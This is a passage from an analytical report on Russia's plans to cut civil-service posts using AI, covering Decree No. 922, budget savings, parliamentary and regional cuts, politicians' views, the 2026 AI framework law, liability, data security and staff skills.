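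Dismissal statistics suggest that few officials were formally laid off. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russia Firing Doctors, Teachers, and Civil Servants* (2026) reports 4,900 official dismissals in public administration and security in the last quarter of 2025. Ukraine is at war with Russia and its intelligence service wants to show that Russia's labour market is collapsing, so it has no reason to understate the number. Even if all of those dismissed had worked in territorial offices, they would be only about 1% of the staff there.

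The same agency points out that private employers often ask people to resign "of their own accord", which keeps them out of the statistics. State bodies may do this too. Still, the low number is consistent with the labour minister's June 2026 statement that reorganisation in the public sector does not mean mass layoffs.

### Cutting posts during a staff shortage

Some of the bodies the decree covers were short of staff when Putin signed it. Five weeks later, the head of the Judicial Department told a meeting of judges that the courts faced a growing caseload, too little money, slow pay growth and a serious staff "hunger". In his speech, *Доклад Генерального директора Судебного департамента* (2024), he said the pay rises in the draft budget, 4.5% in 2025 and 4% in each of the next two years, would not make up for the workload. He wanted the Finance Ministry to provide more.

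A court that cannot fill its posts can meet a 10% reduction target by giving up vacant ones. Its staff and caseload stay the same, but it can no longer fill those posts if applicants turn up.

The department proposed a new electronic system for court records that would remove routine tasks, and also proposed moving posts from quieter courts to busier ones. Here automation would make up for staff the courts can't recruit. In much of the Russian state, AI seems more likely to be used this way than to reduce the number of civil servants as Siluanov described, at least while pay stays low.

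Changes to the hiring rules also suggest that agencies worried more about recruitment than about surplus staff. In late 2024 the Duma passed amendments that let agencies fill most grades of post without the usual competition in 2025 and 2026, as the Novosibirsk region's *Обзор изменений для государственных служащих* describes. Another change that year let agencies put officials they were dismissing into a personnel reserve, a list of candidates for future posts, if no other post was available. Officials who lose their posts in a round of cuts can therefore return to the service later.

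More recent turnover figures cover the whole economy. Russians changed jobs less often in the year to mid-2026, after record turnover in 2023 and 2024, according to Presidential Academy calculations reported in Lenta.ru's *Россияне стали реже менять работу* (2026). Both hiring and departures fell. If the civil service followed the same pattern, agencies would keep staff more easily but find it harder to shrink without dismissals. An agency that loses 15% of its staff a year can shrink by 10% in a year and still replace a third of those who leave. An agency that loses 5% a year needs about two years without hiring to shrink by the same amount.

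Retirement won't free many posts quickly either. The average Russian civil servant is 42, the Presidential Academy's rector told РИА Новости (*Стал известен средний возраст госслужащих в России*, 2026). If officials' ages were spread evenly over a 40-year career, 2.5% would retire each year, and a 15% cut through retirement alone would take six years.

### The Duma and the Federation Council

On 6 November 2026, two weeks after Siluanov's remark, the news outlet РБК reported that both houses of parliament would cut their staffs (officials, not elected members). Two sources in the State Duma expected a cut of about 15%, and three others said 15–20%. A source in the upper house, the Federation Council, said 10–15% (report retold in Псковская Лента Новостей, *В Госдуме и Совфеде сократят штатную численность сотрудников на 15-20%*, 2026). Kommersant's own source also gave 15–20% for the Duma,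 but 10% for the Federation Council (*В Совете федерации и Госдуме сократят аппарат*, 2026).

The available staff numbers for the two chambers are old. The Duma had 1,482 posts in February 2011, according to its speaker at the time, while Kommersant cites official statistics showing 1,815 civil servants there in 2012. The Federation Council had 850 staff in 2016. Based on those figures, the two chambers would lose between 310 and 490 posts together, about one for every thousand people in the territorial offices.

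РБК's sources said the chambers would cut vacant posts first and might then turn to staff of pension age. The Federation Council source said this was because the aim was to save money, and paying dismissed staff severance and compensation for all their unused leave would mean "huge spending".

That argument works only over a short period. Suppose a dismissed official receives four months' pay in severance and another month's pay for unused leave. If the dismissal takes effect on 1 January, the chamber recovers that cost by the end of May and saves a net seven months' pay over the year. If it takes effect on 1 November, the chamber pays out five months' wages and saves only two before the year ends. A manager trying to balance the 2026 budget therefore had good reason to avoid dismissals that November, but could plan them for the following January and save money over the year.

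The chamber would owe pay for unused leave whenever an employee left, so severance is the only extra cost of dismissal. That cost looks less "huge" when compared with the savings. If Duma staff earn about what head-office officials earned in 2024, dismissing 15% of 1,482 people would cost about 120 million roubles and then save about 290 million a year. A wish to avoid a fight with colleagues probably matters as well.

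Cutting vacant posts and those held by people close to retirement is cheap and fairly humane, but it selects posts by who is leaving rather than by the work they involve. If AI made four document clerks unnecessary and the next person to retire was the only specialist in pension law, the chamber would need to retrain a clerk or hire another specialist. The accounts of the parliamentary cuts do not mention AI.

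The chambers are reportedly acting under Decree No. 922, but that decree covers territorial offices and courts, not parliament, and its deadline passed 16 months earlier. An unpublished instruction may have extended it, or the chambers may be following its example. The decree also puts the savings toward bonuses, whereas the Federation Council source and Kommersant both say the purpose is to save budget funds. If the chambers spend the savings on bonuses too, the Duma will have fewer, better-paid staff at the same total cost.

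Duma deputies' aides must now pass a computer test on the constitution and other laws, and the Duma checks them through Poseidon, a government system that looks for signs of corruption in people's income and property. Many deputies could not take on aides who had yet to pass, according to Русская служба The Moscow Times' *В Госдуме и Совфеде задумали сократить до 20% штата сотрудников аппарата* (2026). Aides handle deputies' paperwork and prepare notes on bills, so some of that work may have fallen to the staff the Duma planned to cut.

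### Two governors and the same 15%

The decree does not cover civil servants employed by regional governments. In October 2026 two governors announced cuts of 15%, for different reasons.

Mikhail Kotyukov, who runs the Krasnoyarsk region in Siberia and was one of Siluanov's deputies at the Finance Ministry until 2023, made a similar argument. He said some functions were going digital and the staff would gradually shrink, although there would be no less work. Российская газета's *Штат чиновников сократят в Красноярском крае ради уменьшения бюрократии* (2026) reports that he then told the head of the regional government to propose a way to make a 15% cut. He set the percentage before anyone proposed which posts to cut, whereas the tax service says it started from the workload.

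In the Khabarovsk region in the Far East, Governor Dmitry Demeshin complained that ministries kept passing responsibility to one another. He decided to cut the government's managers by 15%, according to *Демешин сократит 15% чиновников в правительстве Хабаровского края* (Дмитракова, 2026). His method was to merge ministries whose work overlaps, such as housing with energy and forestry with natural resources. Such mergers remove posts without new software. The cut applies to managers, who are probably harder to replace with AI than the clerks below them.

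### What a 10% cut would save

The 2024 figures give a rough maximum for the federal round. Abolishing 40,000 of 400,000 territorial posts at 60,300 roubles a month would free about 29 billion roubles a year. Social contributions, at about 30% of wages, would bring the figure to nearly 38 billion, but agencies pay those into the state's own social fund, which would lose the same amount.

A 7.6% rise in civil servants' salaries in October 2025, reported in The New Times' *Putin signed a decree on the indexation of salaries for officials* (2025), would lift the estimate to about 31 billion roubles. Including head offices would add only another 5 billion, if 40,000 people worked there at 110,000 roubles a month and 10% of the posts were cut.

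The 2026 federal budget, as first approved, set spending at about 44 trillion roubles and the deficit at about 3.8 trillion. A saving of 29 billion is less than 0.1% of that spending and about 0.8% of the deficit. It would be similarly small against the 2027–2029 budget unless that budget were on a completely different scale. Even dismissing all 400,000 territorial officials, whose work includes collecting taxes and running the courts, would save wages worth less than 8% of a deficit the size of 2026's.

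The actual saving depends on which posts go and who keeps the money:

| What happens to 40,000 posts | Yearly saving on wages | Effect on the remaining staff |
|---|---|---|
| The state dismisses the people in them and takes back the pay money | About 29 billion roubles, less severance in the first year | Same pay, and more work unless software takes it over |
| They were vacant, and the state takes back the pay money | Up to 29 billion roubles | Smaller bonuses |
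| They were vacant and had no pay money | Nothing | No change |
| The agencies keep the pay money for bonuses | Nothing | Up to 11% more pay |

The last row shows what the decree requires. A cut outside the decree would probably combine the other rows. For instance, if 30,000 of the posts were unfunded vacancies and the state took back the pay for the other 10,000, it would save about 7 billion roubles a year.

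Dismissing 40,000 people would also cost about 12 billion roubles in severance and leave, at five months' pay each. This would reduce the first year's saving from 29 billion roubles to 17 billion if everyone left in January, or to about 2 billion if they left in July.

Ordinary pay rises can use up much of the rest. A 7.6% rise for the remaining 360,000 officials costs about 20 billion roubles a year, two thirds of the maximum saving, so the total wage bill could be back at its old level after two such rises. This doesn't make the cut pointless, since those officials would have received a rise anyway.

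Siluanov had reasons to look for money. Новая-Европа (2026) reported that Russia began 2026 with a shrinking economy and oil and gas revenue at half its previous level, and that in March the authorities were preparing to cut "non-sensitive" budget spending by 10%. The alternatives to cutting were to borrow more, raise taxes again or draw on the National Wealth Fund, the state's reserve. The wages of surplus officials are small compared with the budget gap, but they are visible, and a government that raises taxes may want to show that it is also cutting its own costs.

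The draft budget allocates 35 billion roubles to the federal AI project over three years, a little more than the maximum saving from post cuts in a single year. If AI made 40,000 posts unnecessary and the Finance Ministry took the money back, the saving could cover the cost of the tools within a few years, but it would barely affect the deficit.

For that to happen in the territorial offices, Putin would have to change what his decree says about the money. Siluanov has more freedom with ministries' head offices, including his own, because the decree does not cover them. Cutting a post there would save the budget nearly twice as much, but far fewer officials work there.

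## Who in Russia thinks officials can be replaced, and what stands in the way

On 29 October 2026, a week after Siluanov's remark, Vladislav Davankov said it was realistic "already today" to cut the number of officials by a third and hand all routine work to AI, according to Ананьева's *Даванков предложил сократить число чиновников на треть* (2026), on the news site Вести. His proposed cut is more than three times as deep as the one in Putin's decree. Davankov is a deputy speaker of the State Duma and belongs to New People, the party whose deputies Siluanov had met ten days earlier.

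His argument is about the labour market, not the budget. He said private firms are short of staff, so former officials would find work there, earn more and make the private sector more efficient. He gave no calculation for the figure of a third.

People in the territorial offices, who earned about 60,000 roubles a month in 2024, could plausibly earn more elsewhere, but they are already free to leave. Those who stay may value a secure job, live in a town with few private employers or lack the skills that firms want, such as welding. Parts of the state, including the courts, are also short of people. Russia's economy was shrinking at the start of 2026, so firms may want fewer recruits than they did a year or two earlier.

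Svetlana Bessarab, a member of the Duma's labour committee, starts from the same shortage, but she sees software as a way to do the work of people employers cannot find. She said in September that AI and automation could help Russia cope with its demographic crisis, according to Парламентская газета's *Депутат Бессараб назвала внедрение ИИ способом компенсировать нехватку работников* (2026). If an agency had 100 posts and 12 vacancies, her approach would only require software to cover the 12 vacant posts, while Davankov would cut 33 posts, at least 21 of them filled.

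Another Duma deputy, Ivachev, predicted on the same day as Davankov that AI could soon begin to replace employees who work only at a computer, РИА Новости reported. He was talking about office workers in general, but many civil servants fit the description.

### Kotyakov's 7.5%

Labour Minister Anton Kotyakov gave a much smaller figure, 7.5%, at the 2026 St Petersburg International Economic Forum when discussing work functions that AI could take over. He said he did not mean cutting jobs. Employers could give some of a person's functions to AI, which would free working time for other things and raise productivity, according to Говорит Москва.

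The radio station's report does not make clear what the 7.5% is a share of. It could be the functions in a list of job descriptions or the hours people work, and those shares may be quite different. Kotyakov was also talking about workers in general, including bus drivers and nurses. Officials handle far more documents than the average worker, so their share is probably higher.

The labour minister has reason to avoid alarming people about their jobs, but his distinction between functions and jobs is consistent with the arithmetic. Even if the 7.5% means working time, a department would need more than 13 people to free one post.

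### Peskov and the case for people

Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said on 28 October that technology would never replace "human attitude and human nature". He was at a meeting of Russia's human rights commissioners, answering a question about the future of their institution, according to Кашеварова; РИА Новости describes the same context. The remark is therefore poor evidence of what the Kremlin thinks about document clerks, although it sounds like an answer to Siluanov and Вести mentioned it at the end of its report on Davankov's proposal. People bring complaints to a commissioner when other officials have failed them, so a human listener matters more there than in a registry.

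On 2 October he said that staff of the presidential administration actively use AI to process information but do not use it to prepare reports for Putin, РИА Новости reported. The two uses are hard to keep separate, since information that AI has summarised may later appear in a report. Still, the distinction suggests that the administration trusts the software with intermediate work and wants people to write what the president reads.

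Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the same administration, said a few days later that the Kremlin uses every available AI tool. He warned against losing sight of context and the people behind the reports, and said neural networks could not replace talking to a person, according to Говорит Москва. On another occasion, the same outlet reported, he called the combination of people and AI "unkillable" and said algorithms should strengthen specialists instead of replacing them. His position leaves open whether the number of officials could fall, since an administration with stronger specialists could still need fewer of them.

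Marina Kim, who sits on the Duma committee for digital development and AI, made the fullest case against replacement three days before Siluanov spoke. She said AI lacks critical thinking and can never meet moral norms or be responsible as a person is. AI might write laws better than deputies, she said, but people would still have to work out how a rule affects different groups of citizens. Мамонова's *В Госдуме считают, что ИИ не сможет заменить чиновников и депутатов* (2026) also reports that she considers AI a potentially powerful tool for routine and analytical tasks in government.

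Kim's point about critical thinking is her weakest, given how well the best models now do a junior auditor's work. Her argument about responsibility is better because it doesn't depend on how capable the software is. But she was mostly arguing against handing all of government to AI, which Davankov did not propose. Both think AI should do routine work, though they would probably disagree about how much of an official's week is routine, and neither gave an estimate.

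### A third against 7.5%

The numbers are easier to compare as minutes in an eight-hour day. The last column of the table covers the 400,000 people in federal territorial offices and is based on the very generous assumption that managers can turn every saved minute into abolished posts.

| Figure | Minutes a day | Equivalent posts out of 400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Danish chatbot users' estimate, 3% of working time | 14 | 12,000 |
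| UK Copilot users' estimate | 26 | 22,000 |
| Kotyakov's 7.5%, if he meant working time | 36 | 30,000 |
| The 2024 decree's minimum cut, 10% | 48 | 40,000 |
| Davankov's third | 160 | 133,000 |

Davankov's figure is more than four times Kotyakov's and about six times what British officials reported. If a third of officials were cut, each remaining official would have to do 50% more work, with or without software.

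This may be possible in some departments. If routine work fills half of a department's week, and checking the software's output takes a third of the time the work used to take, AI saves a third of the week. A department that handles only standard applications might save that much, but inspectors who visit factories would not.

Davankov's "already today" is harder to defend than his figure of a third. The tax service took about 15 years to cut the first third of its staff, and its latest, much faster cut took almost two years to prepare. Cutting a third over ten years, mainly in agencies that mostly process documents, would be ambitious but believable. Cutting a third of all officials now would require the state to drop some of its functions, and Davankov did not name any.

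### Who answers for a decision

If an official wrongly refuses someone a benefit, a manager can discipline the official and a court can overturn the refusal. A manager cannot discipline software, so a person has to be responsible for what it drafts.

A draft law published on 18 March 2026 proposed rules for who is liable when AI causes harm. According to *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), a guide to the draft by the law firm BGP Litigation, each party would be responsible for the stage it could influence. Suppose an AI tool misreads a date of birth and drafts a letter refusing a family a benefit. The system's developer and operator would be liable for the harm if reasonable care would have revealed the fault, unless they had taken steps to prevent such results. An operator that paid could recover the money from the developer by proving that the developer caused the fault.

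The user would be liable only for an unlawful result they obtained deliberately or by breaking the rules of use. An official who followed the instructions and signed the letter in good faith might escape liability under the draft, although other rules on officials' conduct could still apply. The family could challenge the decision before going to court. If the software had made the decision on its own, they could also demand an explanation and a review involving a person.

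The final law omits most of this. A presidential council on civil law criticised the draft, and on 8 July the Duma adopted a different text without the liability provisions, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Putin signed it on 26 July. It is a framework law, which sets out general principles and leaves the details to the government. It took effect on 1 September 2026, apart from some provisions that start on 1 March 2027.

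The law covers only large foundation models, meaning general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). It applies to GigaChat and Yandex's model but not to the tax service's rule-based VAT matching. Even for the models it covers, the law has no scale of risks and does not settle who is responsible for damage, according to Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026).

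Anton Nemkin, a member of the Duma's information policy committee, said legislators had deliberately left out excess detail so that regulation could adapt to new technology. That is reasonable when the technology changes every few months, but it doesn't help an official who has to decide now whether to sign a doubtful letter. Roman Mezentsev, an independent IT expert, wants the rules to specify who is liable when a model produces false information, whether the user, the organisation that introduced the software or the developer. He also wants people to have a right to ask for a human review. Both spoke to the government newspaper, in Куликов and Капранов's *Госдума приняла закон об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

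The liability rules may still return. Denuo treats the March text as the original version of the law the Duma adopted, but *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), by Firm.One, also a law firm, lists it among bills still in preparation. Firm.One adds that developers of approved Russian models can insure themselves against liability for harm.

An older rule, Article 16 of the personal data law, generally forbids decisions with legal consequences for a person if they rest solely on automated processing of that person's data. BGP Litigation says the exception is written consent, which it considers almost impossible to obtain where AI is involved. The rule matters a great deal for benefits and fines but very little for the Finance Ministry's request checker, because agencies, not people, submit the requests.

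Legal responsibility doesn't by itself protect many posts, because one official can sign a hundred decisions as easily as ten. The signature is a real check only if the official spends enough time reading the case. If a case takes ten minutes by hand and three to check, the software saves 70% of the time. When the rules on liability are unclear, an official who fears personal blame for the software's mistakes may spend eight minutes checking, which cuts the saving to 20%. Other officials may assume that the developer will take the blame and stop reading.

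The Finance Ministry seems to be trying to settle for itself who is responsible for decisions made with the help of AI. Borisova, the Financial University lecturer who described the ministry's pilot projects, said it was drafting documents on this (Голубничая). The wording of those documents will probably affect staffing more than the framework law does.

### State data

A budget request can contain the price an agency is willing to pay for a contract, and a tax file contains a company's income. An official who pastes either into a public chatbot gives that information to whoever runs the service.

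Andrei Svintsov, deputy chairman of the Duma's information policy committee, said in August that officials and deputies currently faced "no restrictions" on using neural networks, though he can't have meant this literally, given the personal data law. He said the new law was needed to give bodies with sensitive information, such as the Finance Ministry, the Defence Ministry and the Duma, special closed models. These would most likely run without a connection to the open internet, according to Крюков's *Депутат Свинцов рассказал, какие модели ИИ смогут использовать чиновники* (2026).

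The government can now define cases in which agencies may use only two approved classes of AI model, called sovereign and national. Judging by Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), this restriction is most likely to apply to state information systems, which are official databases and the software around them. The March draft went further by requiring these systems to use models from a register, all of which would have had to meet the security services' requirements, but the Duma dropped the register.

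Closed models address most of the concern about leaks, but they are less useful. A model without internet access can check whether a request adds up and compare it with others in the ministry's files, which is most of what the Finance Ministry's first pilot does. It can't look up the current price of a computer for a village library unless someone loads the price data.

Deputies are still experimenting with open tools. Dmitry Shatunov planned to test Russian and foreign neural networks on analysing legislation, preparing briefing notes and handling citizens' letters, according to Монахова's *В Госдуме предложат ИИ облегчить работу депутатов* (2026). Analysing legislation is harmless because the laws are public. But letters to a deputy may contain a pensioner's diagnosis or a soldier's address, and somebody would have to remove such details before sending a letter to a foreign company's servers.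 The test could still be valuable if he publishes how much time it saved.

AI models can also leak data they were trained on, because they sometimes repeat passages from it. The law lets the government decide how developers get access to data from particular state systems to train their models. Valery Sidorenko, a member of the digital ministry's public council, suggested an explicit ban on training with leaked data, including tax and medical secrets. Such a ban would protect people even if the agency that originally held their data did nothing wrong.

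### Russian models and data centres

Гончарук's *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026) explains that a sovereign model may use only Russian components, while a national one may also include foreign components that their makers have released openly. The developer of a sovereign model must also be able to reproduce its entire development, including training. Both kinds must run in data centres located in Russia and owned by Russian companies. The government will also set a procedure for checking that the models conform to Russian law and traditional moral values, though this should not hinder software that only does arithmetic.

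Dependence on Russian technology is less of an obstacle under the national category, because a Russian company can adapt an open foreign model and run it in Russia. Agencies therefore aren't limited to models that Russian developers can train from scratch. Denuo gives the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of open models that businesses already build on. But if the government insists on sovereign models for the most sensitive work, the Finance Ministry may get weaker tools than agencies whose work is less sensitive.

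Foreign developers or their governments could also stop releasing strong models. Dmitry Peskov, the president's special representative for digital development (not the Kremlin spokesman of the same name), said in July that the world was dividing according to who has access to AI models and who knows how to command them. He said the United States and China were beginning to restrict access to advanced models, according to Мулько's *Песков рассказал о роли человека в новой реальности ИИ* (2026). Models that Russian companies have already downloaded would keep working but would fall behind newer ones.

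The provisions on the two classes start on 1 March 2027, a few months before specialists begin checking requests for the 2028–2030 budget, but systems already in operation have until 1 September 2032 to comply. The ministry could therefore use its present GigaChat tools next year even if Sberbank has not obtained approval for the model by then.

Computing is a more physical problem because data centres can be attacked. On 14 October 2026 Вести carried a headline about an attack on a Sberbank data centre in Balakovo, a city on the Volga. The public evidence here doesn't show that the centre ran anything for the Finance Ministry. But a rule that keeps state data inside Russia leaves that data exposed to wartime attacks on the country.

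Suppose software lets three clerks route the documents that seven used to handle, and the data centre then fails for five days. Working by hand, the three get through about 43% of each day's documents, so they end the week nearly three days behind. The backlog would be a nuisance in February, but in the weeks before the draft budget is due it could hold up requests from every ministry.

Sberbank could run the system in two distant data centres, so that one takes over when the other fails. That costs more, and nobody has published the price of the ministry's tools. The ministry could instead keep a few more people than it needs on an ordinary day, which is inexpensive for a small registry but reduces the saving. Davankov's plan would make an outage worse, because the people who remember how to do the work by hand would have moved to private firms.

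### Errors in official documents

An error in an official document can do more harm than the same error in a private letter, because other officials rely on the document. A wrong date in a decision may spread to a register, a payment and a court file before anyone notices. The person affected then has to persuade several offices to correct it.

Куликов and Капранов report, citing Supreme Court head Igor Krasnov, that courts in ten Russian regions are testing Russian neural networks that transcribe audio recordings of hearings. Court secretaries normally do this work. Errors are easy to check if the court keeps the recording, because anyone who doubts a sentence in the transcript can listen to that moment again. The software would help courts that complain of a staff shortage, though a secretary still has to read the transcript for misheard names and figures.

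A reviewer checking a letter that explains why someone doesn't qualify for a benefit has no recording to consult and must go back to the law and the person's file. A fluent draft can make a wrong legal reference look right. In the simulated benefit cases described earlier, models usually reached the correct outcome but almost never followed the whole procedure. Russian law on such decisions depends heavily on procedure, as administrative law does elsewhere, so a refusal that is correct in substance can still be overturned on appeal.

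The usual reply is that officials make mistakes too. This is a good reply if agencies measure both officials' and AI's mistakes, using reviewers who don't know which decisions AI drafted. If the AI drafts had fewer serious faults, continuing to have officials write them would harm the public. The reviewers should rank faults by the damage they do, because one pension paid to the wrong person matters more than ten clumsy sentences.

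Software errors also tend to repeat. A tired official may misread one form in fifty, at random, while a program that applies a new rule incorrectly will make the same mistake on every form until someone corrects it. Repeated errors are easier to spot and fix at the source, but by then thousands of people may have received the wrong answer.

### Skills

Officials who check AI output need to know where it goes wrong, but Russian agencies rarely mention knowledge of AI when they hire. The consultancy Rodionoff Group counted the digital skills listed in advertisements for 321 civil service vacancies, 228 federal and 93 regional. Only one required knowledge of AI, and two more mentioned AI among the duties, according to CNews's *Госслужащим пока не нужен искусственный интеллект* (2026).

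If the sample represents the whole civil service well, one advertisement in 321 means that the true share is probably below 2%. It may not, because CNews received the results from the consultancy and does not explain how the consultancy chose the vacancies.

A bigger problem is that job advertisements are a poor record of what people do at work. Only 53 of the 321 mentioned Excel and 43 mentioned Word, though surely more than a sixth of civil servants use spreadsheets. 58% listed no explicit digital skill. Personnel departments may be copying old job descriptions or taking basic computer skills for granted. The study is therefore weak evidence that civil servants can't use AI, although it is good evidence that agencies are not yet recruiting for it.

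A shortage of skills is also the easiest of these obstacles to remove. An official can learn in an afternoon to summarise documents with an AI assistant. Learning to catch its mistakes takes longer and depends mostly on knowing the subject, which experienced staff already do. Borisova said the Finance Ministry was helping its employees adapt to the new tools, and Grigorenko has mentioned a national plan for introducing neural networks.

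The way agencies cut staff could still damage this skill. Junior officials learn the rules by checking simple requests, which is the work AI will take over first. An agency that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately, but in ten years it may have few people who can tell whether the software has applied the rules correctly. It could avoid this by having new recruits check a sample of cases by hand before they see the software's answer.
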